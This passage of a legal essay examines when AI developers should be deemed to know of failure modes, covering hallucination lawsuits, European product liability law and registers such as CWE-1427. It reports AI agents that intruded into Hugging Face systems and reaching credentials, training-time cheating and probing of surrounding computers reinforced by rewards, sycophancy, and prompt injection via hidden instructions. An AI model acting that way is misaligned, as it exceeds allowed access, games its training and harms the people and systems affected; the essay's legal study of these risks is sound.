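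A negligence claim does not require that a product be on sale. A chemical company whose experiment leaks into a river cannot excuse itself by saying that the chemical had not yet reached the market. The duty to take reasonable care covers a firm's activities as well as its products, and those activities include running a capable model with its safeguards off. The practical obstacle is showing damage, because Hugging Face said only that the agents had reached several credentials and a limited amount of internal data. If the agents had broken into a hospital and disrupted patients' treatment, the same carelessness could have led to an ordinary injury claim.

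A duty that applies before release might discourage testing if courts make it too expensive. Companies test for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a product needs. The duty should therefore apply to how a developer contains and monitors the test. A firm that tests a model behind good barriers, with someone ready to stop it, should be in a better legal position than one that releases the model without testing it.

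It is less clear how far back into training the duty should reach. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that rewards strengthened both. It thinks this may have contributed to the intrusion. A plaintiff who argued that careless training caused the break-in would have to prove that a better-audited run would have produced a model that stayed within its limits, and nobody yet knows how to prove that. The plaintiff could much more easily connect the harm to a failure to contain the model.

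For other developers, the failure mode probably became known well enough to set a standard of care on 26 August 2026, when OpenAI published its technical report. Before then, a competitor might have missed the significance of an odd result in its own tests. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit filed in November against five companies, alleges that several of them later investigated thousands of similar events, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. These are only allegations, and they group together events of very different seriousness. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with access to tools, and it tells staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. A developer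 that ran a comparable hacking test today without monitoring would have to explain why it had not taken the same precautions.

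## Fabricated answers: what courts have already ruled

Courts have barely begun to rule on prompt injection, jailbreaks, sycophancy or reward hacking, but more than 2,000 decisions deal with fabricated answers. Those decisions concern people who put invented material, mostly fake court cases, into their legal filings. Very few rulings address what the company behind a chatbot should have done, and the most detailed of them favoured the developer.

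### Why models make things up

A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and its developer then trains it further to be a useful assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech traced fabrication to both stages.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples. Birthdays don't. If the text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the model has almost nothing to go on, but it can still produce a date that looks right. Kalai and colleagues compared producing true statements with an easier task, which is sorting an even mix of true and false ones. When there are far more ways to be wrong than right, their result is roughly

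rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

Someone who guesses whether a given birthday is correct will be wrong half the time, so a model that knows no more than that person will be wrong nearly every time it names a date. A related result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong at the end of the first stage of training.

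Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses scores higher on average than one that admits when it doesn't know. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

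Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. Until that happens, a developer whose model often answers "I don't know" may rank lower. That is a commercial burden, but after *The T.J. Hooper* it is not much of a legal excuse. A developer can also score its own training differently without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

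Error rates depend heavily on the question. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites earlier findings that models fabricate most about things that rarely appear in their training text. Law and medicine are full of such things. Searching a legal database before answering does not eliminate fabrication. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination Free?*, in which legal research tools that did this still fabricated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are too old to apply to the models of late 2026, but they show that even tools sold specifically for legal research were not reliably accurate.

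### The lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight to New York in August 2019. He sued more than two years after the flight, so his lawyers had to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit. Their brief supported this argument with six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

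In June 2023 Judge Castel penalised two of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* explains that he penalised them for vouching for the cases after he and the other side had questioned whether they existed, not simply for being fooled.

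In the first wave of such cases, lawyers often said that they had not known a chatbot could invent things, or had thought it worked like a legal database. That excuse did not last long. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest professional body for American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, in which it told lawyers to understand the limits of generative AI before using it in a client's case. Authorities in states including Texas and North Carolina published similar guidance. Every American lawyer was therefore supposed to know about the risk no more than 18 months after the notorious first case, whereas factory owners had decades to learn about theirs.

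One reason for the speed is that the precaution existed before the danger did. Federal rules have long required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they file anything, and looking up a case takes minutes. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, the precaution was new and addressed an old danger. Even a lawyer who had never heard of hallucinations should have read the cases he cited. The date a danger became known matters much less when following an existing duty would have prevented the harm.

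Courts still don't penalise every invented citation. In *United States v. Cohen* the judge declined to, because nobody had established bad faith. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, by contrast, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief. A firm's precautions can also count in its favour. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had written rules on AI and trained over 200 of its staff, and escaped a penalty. The lawyer responsible, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he had deleted the quotation marks but had not corrected what the filing said about the cases.

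These penalties are not damages for negligence. But a client who lost a case because of an invented citation could sue the lawyer for malpractice, and would have little trouble proving that a competent lawyer checks citations.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions about fabricated material. It listed about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill AI, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker (2026) reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases the same month.

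The total tripled in under ten months. More people are using models to write court papers, and judges and opponents now know to look for fabrications, so the increase doesn't show that models became less reliable.

Most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. No professional body sends them ethics opinions, and many use a chatbot because they can't get a lawyer. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for checking citations, which they can use too. But they may not know they need to check, and it's hard to treat the date of the ABA's opinion as the date by which they should have known.

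### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare after travelling. It also linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this (DWW, *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*). Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

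In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). The correct page was one click away, but the tribunal still held Air Canada liable. The airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to double-check information they found there (Law360 Canada, *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*).

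The Moffatt ruling is a popular example of AI liability, but it is weak evidence of when anyone should have known that language models fabricate answers. McMillan, a Canadian law firm, points out in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI at all. ChatGPT came out only at the end of the month in which Moffatt got the chatbot's answer.

The tribunal did not need to establish when fabricated answers became a known problem, because Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. Deployers will often be in the same position, because they use a general-purpose model to answer a narrow set of questions and already have the correct answers.

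### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Moffatt believed what the chatbot told him and lost money. Mark Walters sued over a false statement that its only reader did not believe.

In 2023 a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that Walters, a radio host, was accused in the suit of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the claim from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

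Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. She gave three independent reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes them at length.

One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". The version he was using was also trained on text that predated the lawsuit. The warnings helped OpenAI partly because Riehl already knew how unreliable the answers could be.

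Cason also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent. Walters argued that it was careless to release a product the company knew would make things up. She replied that this would in effect impose strict liability, since a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", however careful it was. Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users were "industry-leading", and Walters did not call anyone to contradict him.

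The remaining reason was that Walters had admitted he suffered no harm.

The judge's reasoning on negligence fits the Hand test. Everybody agreed that the risk was real and that OpenAI knew of it, so nobody disputed the date of knowledge. But the case lacked B, a specific precaution whose cost the judge could weigh against the harm. Fabrication had reached the accepted knowledge stage used for the other failure modes, but Walters did not prove that any mitigation was expected.

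A better-prepared plaintiff might have done so. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is likely to be right. An expert could have asked why ChatGPT did not use such signals before accusing a named person of a crime, or why it did not refuse to summarise a lawsuit newer than its training text. A court would have needed evidence on whether either was practical in early 2023, and OpenAI might well have had a good answer. The paper by Kalai and colleagues would not itself have helped, because it appeared two years after ChatGPT's answer to Riehl.

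Goldman welcomes the result in a post but raises a problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry. OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not. "Industry-leading" is also a comparison with other developers, who may all be doing too little.

AEI, an American think tank, defended the outcome as good policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check AI answers. That seems right for journalists, whose job includes checking, but it is less persuasive for readers who have no practical way to check.

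*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) calls the facts of the case unlikely to recur and lists questions the ruling leaves open, including what happens when the reader believes the answer, when many people receive it, or when the victim has told the developer about the falsehood. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger case on the facts. It alleges that customers stopped doing business with it after an AI system wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

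### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she could not. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI on 4 March, she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied in February 2025. She then used it to write dozens more filings in that case and a second one.

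At least one filing cited a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that Nippon Life says does not exist. When Nippon Life's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case by name, it produced a summary and the same false citation. Because the lawyers supplied the name, this shows that ChatGPT will describe the case as real but does not fully establish that ChatGPT invented it.

Nippon Life is seeking damages from OpenAI. It accuses the company of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence, but not of negligence. To prove interference, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intended someone to break it, which is more than showing that it carelessly failed to foresee a risk.

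In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It called ChatGPT a research aid and said users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It said that whether Dela Torre's arguments were any good was "a question of her actions" (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). Nippon Life replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors them. A court may doubt that a company knows what is in logs no employee has read, as with the flags on Adam Raine's messages. The case was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish (2026) reviewed both sides' arguments in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

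The complaint does not plead negligence, but it contains material for such a claim. It cites *Mata* and a later appeal, *Park v. Kim*, as proof that ChatGPT has a "documented history" of inventing legal citations. Those rulings were about lawyers, but each one also put OpenAI on notice. With more than 2,000 decisions against users, any developer would find it very hard to argue that the next invented case was unexpected.

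*Architectural Negligence*, a Stanford Law School essay on the suit, looks for that notice in OpenAI's publications. These include research on why models hallucinate, technical papers on how the company rewards answers that users like, and system cards that set out each model's remaining risks. The essay argues that a company that has documented a failure so thoroughly cannot call the resulting harm unforeseeable, and it compares the suit with two jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026.

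This argument about foreseeability is convincing, but the dates of the documents matter. OpenAI's paper on hallucination came out in September 2025, eight months after Dela Torre first asked ChatGPT for legal help. Nippon Life also cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion to show that OpenAI's models can pursue goals, but that report describes different models later still, in the summer of 2026.

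Walters did not lose on foreseeability. A system card that admits a risk proves the developer knew about it, but the card may also describe what the developer did about the risk, which is evidence of care. If courts used only the admissions, developers would have a reason to publish less, much as the English noise rulings gave employers a reason not to write memos.

*Designed to Cross*, an earlier essay by the same author and also from Stanford Law School, does propose a precaution OpenAI could have taken, which was to build ChatGPT to refuse to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. The essay says that a reasonable alternative design of this kind existed in 2012, which is hard to accept, since nobody then had a chatbot remotely like ChatGPT. Refusal would also leave many people with nobody to ask about their legal problems, and the essay concedes that Dela Torre used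 the only legal resource she could access.

Fabrication may turn out to be a minor part of the case, since one false citation did not cause years of litigation. Dela Torre seems to have gone ahead because ChatGPT's responses supported her against her lawyer, which is closer to sycophancy than to fabrication.

### When a warning is not enough

In all these cases somebody knew that the answers might be false, and the rulings mostly put the duty to check on whoever could do it easily. Lawyers can look up a case, and an airline can read its own fare rules. Riehl had contacts at the foundation and, according to Cason, ample reason to doubt what he read. So wide knowledge of the flaw shifts some of the duty from the developer to users and deployers, and a developer's warning helps to shift it. But Air Canada could not pass the duty to its customers, and small print saying the chatbot might be wrong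 would probably not have changed that.

A warning does less for people who cannot check the answers they get. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI can say that it tells users not to rely on ChatGPT for professional advice. But patients who need to ask for medical advice are less likely to be able to judge it. The duty therefore has to stay largely with the developer, which could train the model to send people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor.

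The developer's other statements to its customers also matter. *Designed to Cross* criticizes OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. A company that promotes its product's legal skill but disclaims it in the terms of use should expect a jury to ask which message the user was more likely to see.

Whether a warning counts can depend on when it was given. According to Nippon Life's complaint, OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. *Designed to Cross* dates the change to October 2024. If the essay is right, Dela Torre broke a rule that was already in place when she began. If the complaint's more specific date is right, many of her filings came before the rule, so it could not have warned her against them. In that case, the change would also be hard to use as an admission,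 because of the usual American rule about repairs made after an accident.

Even a prominent, well-timed warning reaches only the user. Wolf River Electric's customers may have seen a notice that AI answers can be wrong, but the company that lost their business had no chance to act on it. A warning helps such victims only if it changes what the reader believes, so a developer should have to show that readers pay attention to it.

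A general warning is weakest once the victim has written to the developer about a particular falsehood. The developer then knows what the statement is and whom it hurts, rather than only that its model will say false things about somebody, and it can try to block that one claim without making the whole model reliable. Cason's objection to strict liability would no longer apply, and the date of knowledge would be the day the letter arrived, plus the time a careful company needs to check it.

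## European product liability and the knowledge that was accessible

An American who sues a developer for negligence has to prove that the developer should have known of the failure. Under European product liability law, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but the producer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The date when the defect became discoverable still matters, but the burden of proof is on the producer, who loses if the evidence is unclear.

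The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace the 1985 product liability directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

### Software as a product

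The new directive explicitly lists software as a product, a status lawyers used to dispute. According to the recitals, which are the numbered explanations before the articles, this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. A business that sells someone else's model under its own name can count as one too. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

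Information is not a product, so a mistake in an e-book falls outside the directive. A developer might argue that a chatbot's false medical answer is also information. The better view is probably that the unsafe product is the software that produced the answer, but nobody can be sure until a court decides.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need a different law. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use purely for work, and the destruction of private data. Parents in the position of Adam Raine's could therefore claim under it. Financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself, so someone whose emails an attacker copied through a prompt injection would also have to claim under another law.

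The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October and that Germany published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may at first have to rely on its old law and argue again about whether software is a product.

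### What the victim has to prove

The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Judges must consider how people, including children, could foreseeably use it and whether it can learn after release. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

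Several arguments that help developers in America are weaker in Europe. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and terms of use cannot exclude liability to the victim. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party who exploited the defect, such as the sender of a malicious email.

Defects in AI are hard for an outsider to prove, so under Article 10 a court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

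- The manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. (European technical standards under the AI Act may eventually fill in the details for AI.)
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

Once a victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

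Under European product liability law, a claimant does not have to prove what the manufacturer knew. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done. An injured European could win without such evidence and without citing any research papers. The manufacturer would have to produce the literature and prove that it contained no way of finding the defect.

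### Knowledge during the period of control

To use the defence in Article 11, the manufacturer must prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control.

The part about control is new. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge accessible on the day the producer put the product into circulation mattered. Now a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls it until the developer switches it off, so knowledge that becomes accessible at any time before then also counts.

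The word "or" is ambiguous, but a court should probably require the manufacturer to prove that the defect remained undiscoverable until the harm occurred. A manufacturer might argue that it can choose whichever moment suits it, usually the release date. That reading would make the new words almost pointless, and the recital on this defence mentions only the period of control.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product was released. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but manufacturers must pay for injuries that an update would have prevented.

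A manufacturer is not liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. This exception matters for models that people download, because the publisher cannot make anyone switch to a corrected version.

A large enough update legally turns a product into a new one. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, an update is large enough if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or increases a danger. An AI system's continuous learning can have the same effect. A new ten-year period for claims then begins, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A chatbot released in 2025 could probably come under the new directive after a major update in 2027, though most monthly updates would not be major enough.

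### The journal in Manchuria

Courts have had decades to interpret the older version of the defence. When Britain wrote the 1985 directive into its own law, it excused a producer if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to find the defect. The European Commission thought this turned strict liability back into negligence and took Britain to the European Court of Justice in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

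The judges interpreted the defence strictly. It depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, which the law presumes the producer has, and not on the industry's usual practice or what the particular producer knew. Britain still won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the British wording any differently.

In *Roe*, the English judges considered what anaesthetists knew about ampoules and disregarded what chemists knew. The European test does not limit the relevant knowledge to one field, so an AI developer would be judged against findings in computer security or psychology as well as in machine learning.

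The European Court of Justice set the limit that the knowledge must have been accessible, but left national courts to work out what that means. In an example reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, the court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, had contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar work by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer to the Manchurian study. But he also thought that one expert's opinion could end the defence, even if every other expert disagreed.

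An English judge, Mr Justice Burton, later found the example unclear and asked counsel what would happen if the product were one for which Manchuria was famous. He preferred to apply the exception to unpublished research that a company keeps in its laboratory.

Neither version gives AI developers much protection. AI researchers usually post their papers online for free in English, and translating a paper from Chinese now takes seconds. The remaining excuse is that nobody can read every paper. Mr Justice Mustill had some sympathy with that excuse in a negligence case, but it is not available to a producer whom the law presumes to know the literature.

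The defence can therefore end at the stage of the first report, whereas constructive knowledge in negligence usually requires replication. Ending it that early seems harsh, because a developer cannot act on every alarming preprint. A fair reading of "accessible" would require the report to give enough detail for a competent developer to test its own product for the failure.

Unfortunately, Burton's reading also rewards secrecy. A laboratory that publishes a failure ends the defence for the whole industry, including itself, while one that keeps the finding private may preserve it. Preamble's email to OpenAI in May 2022 would not have counted as accessible knowledge for OpenAI's competitors. It should count for OpenAI itself, because a company can hardly prove that nobody could discover a flaw when it already had a description of that flaw on file, and a court can order it to disclose the file.

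### Infected blood

Burton was deciding *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (High Court of Justice, 2001), brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions from March 1988 onwards. Specialists had known since the 1970s that transfusions could pass on a form of hepatitis that was neither A nor B, but at first they had no test for the virus. Japan introduced one in December 1989, and Britain began screening blood in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the defence should protect them while they had no way to tell which bags were infected.

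Burton rejected this. The defence covers dangers that nobody knows about. Once a danger is known, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, and known risks do not qualify "even if unavoidable in the particular product". A flaw that affects only a few items might qualify once, before anyone has learned that such flaws occur.

The authorities had a duty to supply blood and could not simply stop, but this did not affect their liability. Burton thought they could have accepted responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or otherwise. In negligence, by contrast, the question would have been whether they should have started testing sooner.

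German and Dutch courts reached different results on defects that the producer's checks had missed. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for a claimant injured by an exploding mineral water bottle. The bottle had a hairline crack that had escaped seven inspections in a factory using the latest technology. In *Scholten v The Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply* (1999), a patient had caught HIV from screened blood because the donor's infection was too recent for the test to detect. An Amsterdam court found the blood defective but accepted the development risks defence, since no test could have found the virus in that donation.

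The Dutch decision is hard to reconcile with Burton's. Both came from trial courts, and no court in the European Union has to follow an English one. But Burton's reasoning fits the wording better, because a producer that knows some of its products are infected has discovered the defect, even if it has not found every infected one.

Prompt injection resembles infected blood in that developers know some malicious texts will get through but do not know which. On Burton's reasoning, the defence has been unavailable for prompt injection since soon after September 2022, when the attack became public. Microsoft could not have relied on it by arguing that EchoLeak took a new route past its filters. A developer likewise could not rely on it for a fabricated answer by arguing that nobody could have predicted that particular falsehood.

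Whether the defence is available depends largely on how broadly a court describes the known danger. If "language models sometimes behave unexpectedly" is enough, no AI developer could ever use it. Burton described a much narrower danger, that of infection with a particular disease through a particular product. A court could reasonably ask whether a developer with the earlier knowledge would have known what to test for.

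A manufacturer that loses the defence can still argue that its product was not defective. Burton accepted that people may tolerate a known risk, as they do with the side effects of some drugs, but only if someone has told them about it. Doctors knew that blood could carry hepatitis but rarely told patients, so the doctors' knowledge did not lower the level of safety patients were entitled to expect.

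A developer can lose the development risk defence because specialists knew of a failure mode, but the standard of safety can fall only if the public knows of the risk and accepts it. Most chatbot users have heard that chatbots make mistakes. Far fewer know that instructions in an email can take over an AI assistant, so a developer would find it harder to argue that the public accepts that risk.

### A model updated every month

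Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in Germany in January 2027. It runs the model on its own servers and updates it on the first of every month. In mid-March, a university team posts a preprint reporting that the model sometimes confuses units and recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug when users switch languages mid-conversation. Someone follows such advice and ends up in hospital. Assume the court finds the chatbot defective.

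If the injury happened in February, it came before anyone had described the failure. The company must still prove that the failure was undiscoverable, and the university team discovered it a few weeks later. If the team found it by asking bilingual volunteers to chat with the model, the company could have done the same before the launch, and the defence should fail. If the team needed a testing method that did not exist until March, the company has a good case. The preprint's description of its methods may therefore matter more than its date.

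Suppose the injury happened a week after the preprint appeared. The company still controlled the model, so knowledge available in March counts. It could argue that a week was too short for the news to circulate, and Tesauro's approach gives that argument some support. But it could not argue that it needed more time to develop a fix, because the defence concerns only whether the defect could be discovered. It includes no equivalent of the two years the knitting companies received to hand out ear protectors. The company's safest course would have been to switch off dosage advice until it had a fix.

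By June the company has updated the model three more times and the preprint has been public for over two months, so the company can no longer rely on the development risks defence. Under the 1985 directive, assuming it covered the software, a court would still have asked what was discoverable in January, and the company might have won.

The result changes again if the preprint reports a new example of a familiar failure. Perhaps the team hid an instruction in a laboratory report, and the chatbot followed it and recommended the wrong dose. That is prompt injection, so on Burton's reasoning the company had no defence even on launch day.

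| Date of injury | New kind of failure, 1985 directive | New kind of failure, 2024 directive | New example of a known failure, on Burton's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Defence possible if existing methods would have missed it | Defence possible if existing methods would have missed it | No defence |
| One week after the preprint | As in February | Doubtful | No defence |
| June 2027 | As in February | No defence | No defence |

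Lawyers in such a case would argue at length about whether the preprint described something new, and perhaps about when the failure entered the model. If the February update introduced it, the company could not avoid liability by arguing that the January version was safe, but it could still try to prove that the new defect was undiscoverable.

### Whether the defence should exist

Under Article 18, a member state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep that rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Luxembourg and Finland had such a rule by the time of Burton's judgment. Other member states can introduce one for specific categories of product if it serves the public interest and goes no further than necessary, after giving the Commission up to six months to comment. A government could use this power for AI systems that give medical advice, for example.

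The usual argument for the defence is that it protects innovation. Manufacturers can't take precautions against a danger that nobody could have found, so making them pay for it raises the cost of new products without making existing ones safer. Undiscovered dangers are also hard for insurers to price, because they estimate risks largely from past claims. If insurers responded by excluding AI or charging heavily to cover it, small developers would suffer most. The Commission has to report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030, which should provide better evidence.

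One objection to the defence is that it leaves the cost of an undiscoverable defect with the person who was hurt. Denning accepted that outcome for hospitals in *Roe*, but a company with millions of customers can spread the cost through its prices, which a patient cannot do. Liability for unknown dangers would also give developers a reason to look for them, and in AI the developers do much of the research. The law's history also counts against the defence. European governments began discussing the first directive around 1970 because of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, yet the defence would excuse a manufacturer that proved nobody could have discovered such an effect.

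Politicians are having a similar argument about AI liability more generally. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member answered the appeal to innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a good argument for strict liability but has little bearing on this defence, because manufacturers have long known that chargers can overheat.

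The defence may matter less to the big AI developers than either side supposes, because they control their models for years after release and many of the failures that hurt people will be of a kind that researchers have already described. It is more useful to a company that sells a talking toy with a built-in model that cannot be updated. That company loses control of the toy at the point of sale, so later research cannot count against it. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to build products they cannot repair, even though most failures come to light after release.

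## Bodies that could announce the date

The judges in the English noise cases could take their starting year from a ministry booklet. AI has no equivalent, so lawyers must work out afterwards, from papers, blog posts and internal emails, when a developer should have known of a failure mode. A public body could settle much of this in advance by announcing that a failure is real and that developers should address it. The weight of such an announcement would depend on who made it, what evidence supported it, how quickly it came, and whether anyone had a legal duty to act on it.

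### Registers of software flaws

Software security has done this for decades. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, describes kinds of mistakes, such as SQL injection. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns a number to each flaw in a particular product, as it did for EchoLeak.

Prompt injection entered the CWE on 19 November 2024, 26 months after Willison named the attack. MITRE's *CWE-1427* records that Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June and that a working group on AI then commented on it. The entry adds nothing to the case against OpenAI or Microsoft, which knew about the attack long before, but it would be more useful against an ordinary software firm that claimed in 2025 that its profession had yet to recognise the problem.

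The entry's advice is weaker than its definition. MITRE rates cleaning users' input as highly effective, which is true of its first example, a program that expects a short code such as "CWE-77" and can reject anything else. An email assistant can't be that strict because it has to accept ordinary prose. In the second example, the programmer tells a chatbot to refuse requests for a secret token. MITRE then considers the risk "significantly mitigated", though it also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt. A developer who added only the instruction could still lose the token to a cleverly worded request. A court could safely use the entry to establish when the failure was known, but should be slower to accept it as proof that a precaution was good enough.

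MITRE also warns that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection may have different root causes from the weakness it describes. ATLAS, its separate catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The closest CWE entry for fabricated answers covers products that fail to check a generative model's output. MITRE lists that entry among the weaknesses specific to AI.

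OWASP was quicker, putting prompt injection at the top of its list in 2023. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the ranking as the judgment of hundreds of security professionals, who treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and kept prompt injection first in the 2025 edition. Experts can make such rankings quickly because they don't have to wait for anyone to get hurt. For the same reason, the rankings are better evidence that specialists were worried than that the danger was large.

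CVE numbers come from hundreds of organisations. The scheme is voluntary, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) lets authorised bodies assign the numbers, often for their own products. In October 2026, for example, GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, assigned a number to a prompt injection flaw in its own AI agent. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed them.

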